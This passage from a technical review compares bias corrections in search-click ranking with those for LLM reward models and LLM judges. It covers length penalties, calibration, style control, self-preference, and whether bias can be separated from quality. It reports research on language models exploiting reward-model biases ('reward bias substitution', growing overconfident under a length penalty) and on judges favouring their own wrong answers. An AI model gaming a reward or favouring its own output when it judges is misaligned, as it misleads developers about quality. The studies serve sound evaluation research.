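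Dubois and colleagues also found a way to cheat the length correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, although the raw win rate was only 3.7%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ, the length coefficient, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2% by making the regression attribute poor results to the model before length.

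### Style control

Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on the leaderboard and Claude so low, and reported that the ranking changed after controlling for length and markdown. Style control adds these features to the Bradley-Terry model, in outline like this:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + β₁ × length difference + β₂ × formatting difference

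The scores s_A and s_B then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds, because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Developers might have turned to warmth once formatting stopped improving their models' rankings, but the change could have many other causes. Arena warns that its analysis is only observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

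### Correcting the reward

The simplest correction for a reward model is a length penalty:

corrected reward = reward − α × length

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a penalty that subtracts 0.001 from an answer's reward for each character. Such a penalty assumes that each character inflates the reward by the same amount.

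Zeyu Huang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of length from the reward model's own scores. Their method, after-the-fact calibration, assumes that each reward is the sum of a quality part and a part that depends only on length. It fits a smooth curve, b, to the rewards of answers of similar length, and subtracts it:

corrected reward = reward − b(length)

Neither method requires retraining the reward model. ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, does. It gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length:

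reward = quality score + length score

As Dubois and colleagues describe it, the reward model learns to predict length along with the reward so that the two can be separated. The developer then trains the language model using only the quality score.

Shinoda and colleagues tested the penalty and the calibration on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is sometimes more stylish and sometimes plainer. The table shows how often the reward model FsfairX chose the better answer. The last column also includes a third group of pairs.

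| Correction | Better answer is more stylish | Better answer is plainer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

In one reward model, calibration replaced a preference for stylish answers with a preference for plain ones, and overall accuracy didn't change. Calibration worked much better on another reward model, GRM, whose accuracy was then 69.5% when the better answer was more stylish and 67.0% when it was plainer.

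Shinoda and colleagues propose a narrower correction. They find the neurons (less than 2% of the total) whose activity correlates most with length and four other surface features, and fix each neuron's activity at its median. This avoided the trade-off on FsfairX, but mainly because it changed the results in the first two columns by less than a point each.

Calibration can also go wrong when it mixes different kinds of question. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to answers to factual questions and 3 points to essays, which are 600 words longer. For any one question, length makes no difference to the score. Across all questions, though, the score rises by 1 point per 300 words, and calibration subtracts that increase. Among several essays on the same topic, the shortest will now get the highest score.

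Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models all favoured shorter ones after calibration, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The correlation within a prompt is the one that matters for choosing the best of several answers, because that choice compares answers to the same prompt.

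### Removing a length direction

A reward model turns each question and answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and then converts these into a score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove the part of the activations that represents length. They average the activations for verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and scale the difference to length one. This gives a direction, p. For any answer with activations h, the corrected activations are:

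h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far the activations point in the length direction. For example, if p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then p · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. The reward model then scores h′ as usual.

Fein and colleagues measured length bias using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each problem, they had a small Llama model write a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the correct answer into a longer version averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the longer version.

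| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Verbose correct, before | Concise correct, after | Verbose correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers to these problems and has the familiar bias toward longer ones. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often choose a wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts can overcorrect. The study included no versions of these models trained without the curation, so the cause is unconfirmed.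 A reader might also reasonably dislike a 477-word solution to a school maths problem, but not enough to prefer a wrong answer.

On RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, however, the newer models' rewards rose with length (correlations between 0.27 and 0.47). Removing the direction slightly increased these correlations, while for DeBERTa it reduced the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

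Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. When they fitted length directions separately for each kind of prompt, the correction improved the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate for four of the five reward models. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. These gains are small, but they were measured on the answers the reward models selected.

### When length carries information

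Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing the whole link between length and reward would penalize useful detail. Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what would happen if two models wrote equally long answers, but users read the answers at their actual lengths. Fein and colleagues aim only to prevent wordiness alone from making a wrong answer beat a right one, and they accept that length can otherwise affect the reward.

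Lamparth and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a correction has gone too far. The developer subtracts only a fraction, c, of the estimated length effect:

corrected reward = reward − c × length effect

The developer then trains a language model with each of several values of c and measures the quality of its answers. If quality improves at c = 0.5 but falls at c = 1, the full correction was too strong. If every value makes the answers worse, the length effect contained information about quality. The measure of quality must not favour long or short answers, which is hard to guarantee for open-ended questions.

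### A penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a length penalty. For each prompt the model wrote four answers, and training made it more likely to write the ones that scored above the group's average. The reward was:

corrected reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

There were four training runs for each of three values of λ. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and TriviaQA is a set of factual questions without answer options. Confidence is the average probability the model gave that its TriviaQA answers were right.

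| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest length penalty shortened the answers by a sixth, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Confidence and accuracy changed little when the model was trained without a penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: correcting for one bias leads the model to exploit another.

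A model under pressure to be brief likely drops its caveats both because they take up words and because reward models score hedged answers lower. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, so the penalty may also have damaged the model's answers in some other way. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain too, since the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The penalty did not make the model significantly more likely to change its answer when a user pushed back. A length penalty might have been expected to encourage flattery, because in a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to Reddit posts, answers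 that sided with a poster whom other users had judged to be at fault were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

### What a fixed set of answers can't show

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by counting how often it picks the better of two. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can always tell whether the correction will work in training, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. They distinguish four main outcomes:

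| Effect on answer quality after training | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

They also count it as substitution if quality stays the same while another bias changes.

The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same test answers, so every such check gives the same result in all four. Only the language model at the start of training differs, yet each case ends in a different outcome. The starting model matters because training mostly makes some of its existing kinds of answer more common. In the simplified setting of the proof, the average change in a feature such as confidence is:

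change = covariance of the feature with the reward / β

The covariance measures how the feature and the reward vary together across the starting model's answers, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the reward is quality plus length, β is 1, and confidence is unrelated to quality. If confidence is also unrelated to length, training doesn't change it, with or without a length correction. But a different starting model might be more confident in its short answers, with a covariance of −0.5 between confidence and length. The uncorrected reward would then lower its confidence by 0.5, because training favours long answers. Removing length from the reward prevents this drop, so the model ends up more confident than it would have without the correction. The fixed test answers don't distinguish these two starting models.

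The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. Fixed tests do have some value. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models by Xueru Wen and colleagues, in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark correlated at 0.75 with how well the models picked the best of several answers and at 0.61 with how well they worked for training.

To tell the four outcomes apart, a developer needs to train one language model on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compare their answers on true quality and every other bias of concern. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough, but that is true almost by definition because these measurements define the outcomes. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and using two or more different starting models. Instead of training, a developer can use each reward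 to pick the best of many answers, which takes less compute. Either way, the result covers only the biases that the developer thought to measure.

None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all this evidence. Five, including Fein and colleagues' method, lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve improved the answers of a trained or selected model, but their developers hadn't checked enough other biases to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen had no measurement of quality after training or selection. Many of these corrections may work well, but the published results aren't enough to confirm it.

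### The next round of clicks

Correcting a search engine for position also changes its future data. A page that moves from eighth place to second gets more clicks, and those clicks become training data for the next version of the ranking. This can help, because users look at pages they rarely reached before. But it can also strengthen a bias that the correction doesn't remove. Inverse propensity scoring removes the influence of position but not that of a catchy title, which then counts for relatively more. A ranking corrected only for position could therefore promote pages with catchy titles. This follows from the formula, but the experiments on position correction didn't test for it.

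A ranking system can only reorder existing pages, whereas a language model in training writes new answers and can drift towards kinds that were rare in the preference data. The reward model in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment also stayed fixed, so no new human judgments could reveal the drift. A search engine gets new clicks every day, and companies often test a new ranking on live users, as Google did in Gmail. Such a test shows how users respond to the results a correction produces, but clicks could rise because the pages are better or because the titles are catchier.

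## Does a judge's preference for its own text have a counterpart in search?

When a language model judges answers it wrote itself, it may favour them because they are better. It may also favour them because the wording is familiar, in which case it should rate similar text by other authors just as highly. Or it may recognize the text as its own, in which case a label naming another author should weaken the preference. Only a preference based on familiarity or recognition counts as self-preference bias.

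Search users don't write the results they click, so search has no exact counterpart. The nearest candidates are users' preference for familiar websites and the way a search engine learns from clicks on its own rankings.

### Recognition and familiarity

The recognition account comes from a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles. Each model was then given pairs of summaries and asked to pick the better one and, separately, the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%, but GPT-4 favored its own summaries considerably more strongly than people did.

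Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. With 500 training examples, recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in line with it. This is consistent with recognition causing the preference but doesn't prove it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship, so the two scores may rise together whatever the training. Falsely labeling who wrote each summary also gave mixed results. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary was labeled as theirs. On the other set, and with Llama 2 as the judge, the labels made no clear difference.

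Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed instead that judges favour their own text because it is familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each token of a text, as models generally do with their own. They compared the judgements of six open models with human votes from Chatbot Arena, and four of the models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At equal perplexity, most of the models treated their own answers and other models' answers alike.

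GPT-4 had the largest bias toward its own answers in the tests, but perplexity could not be calculated for it. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The bias score is the difference, 0.520.

But a judge with no self-preference could get a similar score. If GPT-4's answer is better 90% of the time and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time, half of the votes for the rival are mistakes. A judge that always picks the better answer would then agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes for the rival, which gives a bias score of 0.49.

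### When the judge's own answer is wrong

An answer key avoids this problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual and coding questions. Using only the questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, they calculated:

legitimate share = times the judge chose its own correct answer / times it chose its own answer

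harmful rate = times the judge chose its own wrong answer / times its own answer was wrong

On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 96.6% but also a harmful rate of 86%, which is possible because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. Judges that were better at solving problems were more accurate overall but tended to have higher harmful rates, especially on maths and factual questions.

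Even a harmful rate of 86% needn't mean that the judge favours its own text. A model that miscalculates 17 × 24 as 398 when answering may make the same mistake when judging. It would then prefer any answer of 398, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a baseline to deal with this. For each question the judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and kept the same correct rival. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

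P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

The table shows three of their judges on MATH500 and MMLU.

| Judge | Test | Questions judge got wrong | Picks its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | MATH500 | 99 | 42.7% | +1.4 points |
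| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 123 | 43.2% | +0.9 points |

On MATH500, the baseline reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.8%. That average is misleading because self-preference fell below zero for seven of the eleven judges, which offset the sizeable preference that remained in others, such as Qwen2.5-72B. On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still favoured their own wrong answers by a statistically significant amount.

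The judge might still favour its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake again when judging, if the other model made a different one. Roytburg and colleagues reran the analysis using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer. The results were similar, though noisier, so repeated mistakes probably don't explain all of the remaining preference.

### Grading one requirement at a time

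Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges that mark each item on a checklist as met or not met. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the items were tests that a program should pass, so running the program gave the right answer. For each of 12 judges, they calculated:

ratio = share of its own failures it marks as passes / share of unrelated models' failures it marks as passes

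A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5's verdicts were still correct 97% of the time, and a ratio can be very large when both error rates are small. On simpler requirements, such as using no commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and for most judges chance could explain the difference from 1.

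Familiarity didn't fully account for the bias. Among the programs that were easiest for each judge to predict, the ratio across nine open-weight judges was still 1.48, but for medical conversations it was only 1.03. Few of the judges' own outputs had higher perplexity, so the comparison provides little evidence about less predictable text.

Recognition fitted better, with a ratio on the programs of 1.88 when the judge identified the work as its own and 0.72 when it didn't. But the judge may identify a program as its own because it would have written the same thing, including the same mistake. A judge that misreads a problem can write a faulty program and later pass it because of the same misreading. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how hard they were for all 12 judges to grade, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. This grouping controls for general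 difficulty but not for errors that only one judge makes.

### One answer, several judges

Researchers can measure self-preference without an answer key by having different models judge the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight anonymous answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

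The physicians' review is incomplete, so nobody knows which judges were right about which answers. But all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, and they can't all be right, because moving one answer up a ranking moves another down.

Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 is also hard to compare with the others because the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place.

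The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four model families, none of which judged its own text. Answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the others. Looking at one judge at a time would have misleadingly suggested that Qwen favoured its family by 16 points and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. With the answers held fixed, each family had an advantage of 7.6 points.

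The same-family effect shrank by 61% after controlling for how predictable each answer was to the judge. Familiarity may therefore explain much of it, but the evidence is correlational and a significant effect remained.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes a test that removes differences in wording. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, then scored the selections. Without labels, the average self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. That figure adjusts for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excludes two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

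The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, regardless of the selection's actual source. For research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

In the medical study, however, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. The difference may arise because the label "your own" is unambiguous, while a model may not recognize a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own.

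### Trusting a familiar website

Ieong, Mishra and colleagues (2012), in *Domain bias in web search*, found that people rated the same snippet as more relevant when it came with a well-known domain than with a lesser-known one. Like the experiment with "own" labels, theirs changed only the apparent source of the text. It also separates domain bias, which comes from a result's domain, from trust bias, which comes from its rank.

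A preference for certain domains most resembles self-preference when the judge is shown a label naming each text's author. The results page shows the domain, but most judges see no author's name and still favour their own text. Users, unlike a judge, also have to choose before reading the page, so a website's record is useful evidence for them. *Generating Domain-Based Training Data for Tail Queries* (2012), a patent application by the same researchers, treats "domain trust" as an indication of what users want, which suggests that they didn't regard this trust purely as an error.

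The preferences also have different origins. Users can learn from experience that a website is reliable, and many of them share that opinion. Some people favour particular domains much more than others do, which is closer to a judge ranking an answer higher than other judges do, but these people didn't write the pages. A judge's preference can come from the same training that shaped the answer, so its judgements and its writing may share faults.

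### Learning from its own choices

A search engine that trains on its own click log can reinforce its own rankings. In Google's "currency conversion" example, raw clicks would have kept the first link on top even if it was no better than the second.

Pombal and colleagues warn that a model can fall into a similar loop if it improves itself using its own verdicts. For example, a model might write half of its answers in its usual style and half in another, equally good one. If, as judge, it adds 0.5 to the log-odds of answers in its usual style, they win 62% of comparisons against the other kind. If it compares random pairs and training makes it copy the winners exactly, the usual style's share grows from 50% to 56% after one round and 93% after ten. Real training copies the winners less exactly, but the share would move in the same direction.

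The search loop can occur without such a preference. The first link would get extra clicks whichever engine had put it there, so showing the two links in both orders would reveal that it is no better. In the judging example, the model already reads both answers, and swapping them doesn't change the result. Search clicks also come from people outside the system, so they can contradict the engine's ranking once it corrects for position, whereas a model that writes and judges its own training data has no outside judgments to correct it.

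An ordinary leaderboard has no feedback loop, because the developer chooses which answers the judge evaluates and the verdicts don't change them. Self-preference can still distort the ranking, but it grows only if the verdicts influence what a model learns or writes next.

### Other judges, hidden names and answer keys

Researchers in both fields have proposed giving less weight to choices that are likely to be biased. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing May Discount Clicks On Popular Domain Names* (2011) quotes the domain-bias paper on the need to discount clicks on reputable domains. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a judge's ratings of text that is unusually predictable to that judge. Either discount can be too large, since reputable sites may have better pages and predictable answers may be clearer.

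Hiding authorship is easy, and it prevents the effect of labelling an answer as the judge's own. It doesn't hide style, though, and the eight medical judges favoured their own answers without seeing any names. Another model could paraphrase every answer to disguise the style, but that may also change the quality.

Adding judges from other families helps more. On the programming problems, a majority vote of five judges cut GPT-5's ratio from 20.2 to 4.2. GPT-5 was still one of the five, and judges from different families often miss the same failures. A developer could bar each judge from voting on its own family's answers, but models judged by lenient rivals would then have an advantage unless the developer also corrected for each judge's strictness.

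Asking the judge to reason first has given mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The benefit was inconsistent when other models' wrong answers were used as a baseline, and Roytburg and colleagues found that self-preference seemed to increase in Qwen models. Reasoning may help a judge catch mistakes in general without reducing its bias toward its own answers. Changing the judge's training is another option, since *Beyond the Surface* reports that a judge's response style and later training data both affect the bias.

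Where trusted labels exist, using them is the most direct remedy for self-preference. For code, the developer should run the tests, because a model that checks its own work can still favor it, even with a precise checklist. For questions without an answer key, Chen and colleagues recommend checking how well a model performs a task before using it to judge that task, because harmful self-preference arises on the questions the model gets wrong.

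## Can bias be separated from quality using the comparisons alone?

Many corrections estimate a bias from the same clicks or verdicts they then correct. This works only if bias and quality can be separated using those data. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. If a quantity isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't help, because different explanations predict exactly the same data.

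### Two documents that never move

Suppose a search engine always shows document A first and document B second. A gets 0.4 clicks per view and B gets 0.2. In the position-based model, each rate is examination times relevance. If users always examine the first result, A's relevance is 0.4, but B's could be almost anything:

| How often users examine rank 2 | B's relevance | Predicted clicks on B | More relevant document |
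|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 | A |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 | Neither |
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.2 | B |

Another million searches would make the estimate of 0.2 more precise but wouldn't rule out any of these rows. Moving A to second place would show which row is correct. If A's click rate there is 0.2, users examine rank 2 half as often as rank 1, and B is as relevant as A. If it's still 0.4, users always examine rank 2, and B is half as relevant as A.

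### Linking the ranks

Clicks can determine relevance even if the engine doesn't show every document at every rank. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition, using a graph with a dot for each rank. A line joins two dots if the log contains the same document at both ranks for the same query. Clicks determine relevance, up to a common multiplier, if and only if the lines connect all the dots into one network.

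Each line between two ranks fixes the ratio of their examination probabilities. These ratios multiply along a path, as in Google's swaps of neighbouring results, even if the lines come from different queries, so nine lines can connect all ten ranks. But if no document ever moves between the top five ranks and the bottom five, the ratio between the two groups isn't fixed. Halving the relevance of every document in the bottom five and doubling the examination probabilities there would leave every predicted click rate unchanged, as long as no probability goes above 1.

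Chen and colleagues simulated clicks on ranks that formed two separate groups. Three standard methods predicted the click rates almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates correlated with the true relevance at only 0.58 to 0.83. Ignoring position bias gave a correlation of 0.52. Moving one document to the other group and collecting enough clicks on it there raised all three correlations to at least 0.98. Assuming that users examine two neighbouring ranks, one from each group, equally often gave 0.975 without new data. This assumption works less well when the two ranks are further apart.

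Describing the page in more detail makes the condition harder to meet. In tests on two public data sets, the ranks were connected when position was the only source of bias. When Chen and colleagues also gave each result a random context type, 20 types were enough to disconnect the network on one data set and 200 on the other. In TianGong-ST, a large log of real searches, combining each result's position and type gave 20,704 kinds of presentation, which fell into 2,900 unconnected groups. In the extreme case where every result has its own presentation, a model could rate all documents equally relevant and attribute every difference in clicks to presentation.

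Similar documents shown at different ranks can help separate position bias from quality. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied this in two-tower models. Such documents are enough if the model scores documents from their features and small changes in the features make only small changes in the score. In their simulations, models of this kind recovered the true position bias even when no document ever changed rank, while a model with a separate score for every document could not. But the more features a model uses, the fewer documents are similar in all of them, and a deep network may give nearly identical documents quite different scores.

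Another solution is to measure position bias in a separate experiment. In *Contrasting Neural Click Models and Pointwise IPS Rankers*, Hager, de Rijke and Zoeter proved that a position-based click model recovers the true relevance on average if it has the correct examination probabilities. They cite work by Harrie Oosterhuis showing that this is not guaranteed when the model has to learn relevance and examination probabilities at the same time.

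*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) represents uncertainty by estimating a range of plausible values for each examination probability and relevance, instead of a single number. That would be useful for document B, but the ranges are only a rough guide to the uncertainty. In theory, the training method scores best when each range shrinks to a single point, even if other points fit the data equally well.

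### When the old ranking was good

Several studies have found that two-tower models get worse as the ranking system that collected the clicks gets better. In 2023, Yunan Zhang and colleagues attributed this to confounding, because rank and relevance are more closely correlated in a better system. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) also notes that position and relevance are closely linked in real search logs.

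In the two-tower study, Hager and colleagues argue that this coupling isn't enough to cause the problem, because the model accounts for both rank and document features. They prove that if the model is identifiable and can match the true click probabilities, the old ranking has no effect on its estimates. The old ranking does matter when the model's errors are related to where documents appeared, for example because the old system used information the new model lacks.

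Suppose users examine rank 2 half as often as rank 1. Two news articles have identical inputs in the new model, but one is fresh, with a relevance of 0.6, and the other is stale, with a relevance of 0.4. The old system used the dates to put the fresh article first. The fresh article gets 0.6 clicks per view, and the stale one gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The new model can't distinguish the articles, so it attributes the whole difference to rank and estimates that users examine rank 2 only a third as often as rank 1. Inverse propensity scoring would then give clicks at rank 2 a weight of 3 instead of 2 and overrate articles shown there. If the old system had put the stale article first, the click rates would be 0.4 and 0.3, and the estimate would be three-quarters. A random order would give average click rates of 0.5 and 0.25, and the correct estimate of one half.

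Hager and colleagues saw this in simulations where the old system used 136 features and the new model only 100. The less random the old rankings were, the further the estimates of position bias were from the truth. Rankings that put the best documents last distorted the estimates as much as good rankings did. Some earlier simulations had created the problem by accident, because their "good" rankings sorted documents by human ratings, which the available features can't fully predict.

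The researchers also tried weighting each record by the inverse of the share of searches in which the old system put that document at that rank. When the rankings varied, this removed the old ranking's influence, but not the errors the model would have made on random rankings. When the rankings never varied, the weighting had no effect.

### The Baidu tests

Few public data sets contain both real clicks and enough human ratings to test these corrections. The largest is Baidu-ULTR, with 1.2 billion sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu and ratings for about 7,000 queries. Its creators tested four corrections and found that none did significantly better overall than training on raw clicks. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) noticed that ordering the rated documents randomly would have beaten all of them. They therefore trained their own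 language model to represent the queries and documents, and repeated the comparison using 1.8 million sessions.

The clicks certainly had a position bias to correct. Four methods all estimated that attention falls steeply down the page. Three of them compare clicks on the same document at different ranks, and the fourth uses expectation-maximization.

The table shows DCG@10, a version of NDCG@10 with no fixed maximum, calculated from the human ratings. A random order scored 6.69.

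| What training compares | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 (inverse propensity scoring), 7.64 (two-tower), 7.66 (expectation-maximization) |
| The whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 (inverse propensity scoring), 7.89 (dual learning) |
| Pairs of results | 8.23 | 8.22 (pairwise debiasing) |

The best correction added 0.11, while switching from single results to pairs added 0.69 without any correction. BM25, a keyword-matching formula that doesn't use clicks, scored 9.54, higher than everything else in the table.

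Hager and colleagues also applied the corrections while training the language model itself, with one run for each method. The two-tower correction raised the score for single results from 7.25 to 7.46, but inverse propensity scoring lowered it to 6.30. For whole lists, dual learning lowered the score from 8.48 without a correction to 7.80, and inverse propensity scoring lowered it to 7.45.

The corrections improved click predictions, so the models had learned something about position. But Chen and colleagues' simulation showed that a model can predict clicks well and still be wrong about relevance.

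The researchers think relevance was probably identifiable in the Baidu data, because their four estimates of position bias agreed. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also suspect that documents changed rank due to context the log doesn't record, not by chance. If Baidu moved a page up when that context made it more relevant, all four methods could make the same mistake, as with the fresh and stale articles.

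Other explanations are at least as plausible. Raters and users may want different things. The rated documents also came from the top 1,000 candidates for each query, whereas users had clicked only on pages that reached the top ten. A model trained to order ten fairly good pages may do badly on pages that Baidu would never have shown, which might be why BM25 did so well. These results also come from only one search engine. In the 2018 test on another commercial engine, dual learning clearly beat training on raw clicks.

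### Trading length against quality

A judge's preference for long or elaborate answers causes the same problem as a document that never changes rank. The usual correction adds a bias term to the Bradley-Terry model. Xu and colleagues write it like this, where q is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's preference for elaboration:

log-odds that A beats B = q_A − q_B + c × (x_A − x_B) + order-effect term

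Now add any number δ to the quality of every elaborated answer, and subtract δ from c:

(q_A + δx_A) − (q_B + δx_B) + (c − δ) × (x_A − x_B) = q_A − q_B + c × (x_A − x_B)

The δ terms cancel, so every predicted verdict stays the same. The comparisons can determine only an answer's apparent score, q + cx.

Suppose an elaborated answer has an apparent score of 1.4 and a terse one has 1.0. The table shows two ways to read these scores.

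| Reading | Quality of elaborated answer | Bias | Quality of terse answer | Elaborated answer wins | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 60% | Elaborated |
| Some bias | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 60% | Terse |

Both readings predict the same result against every other answer too, whether that answer is terse or elaborated.

Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from four judges. They fixed c at a range of values, refitted the rest of the model each time, and calculated the probability it gave to the recorded verdicts. The logarithm of that probability was the same to four decimal places for every value of c. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but gave no more information about c. The algebra guarantees this, so the test mainly confirms that the researchers' calculations match the proof.

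Software will still produce an estimate of c, because the fitting usually includes a prior, which favours small values when several solutions fit equally well. With a weak prior and a yes-or-no feature such as elaboration, the estimate is close to:

c ≈ average apparent score of elaborated answers − average apparent score of terse answers

If the elaborated answers average 0.9 and the terse ones 0.1, c is about 0.8, and the answer with an apparent score of 1.4 drops to 0.6. This assumes that the two groups are equally good on average. If the elaborated answers really are better, the correction removes some of the quality it was meant to measure.

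The proof applies when every answer has its own quality score and a fixed length or style. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's style control instead give each model one score. Because a model's answers vary in length, the data can then determine a length coefficient, but treating the whole coefficient as bias is still an assumption.

### When the assumption holds

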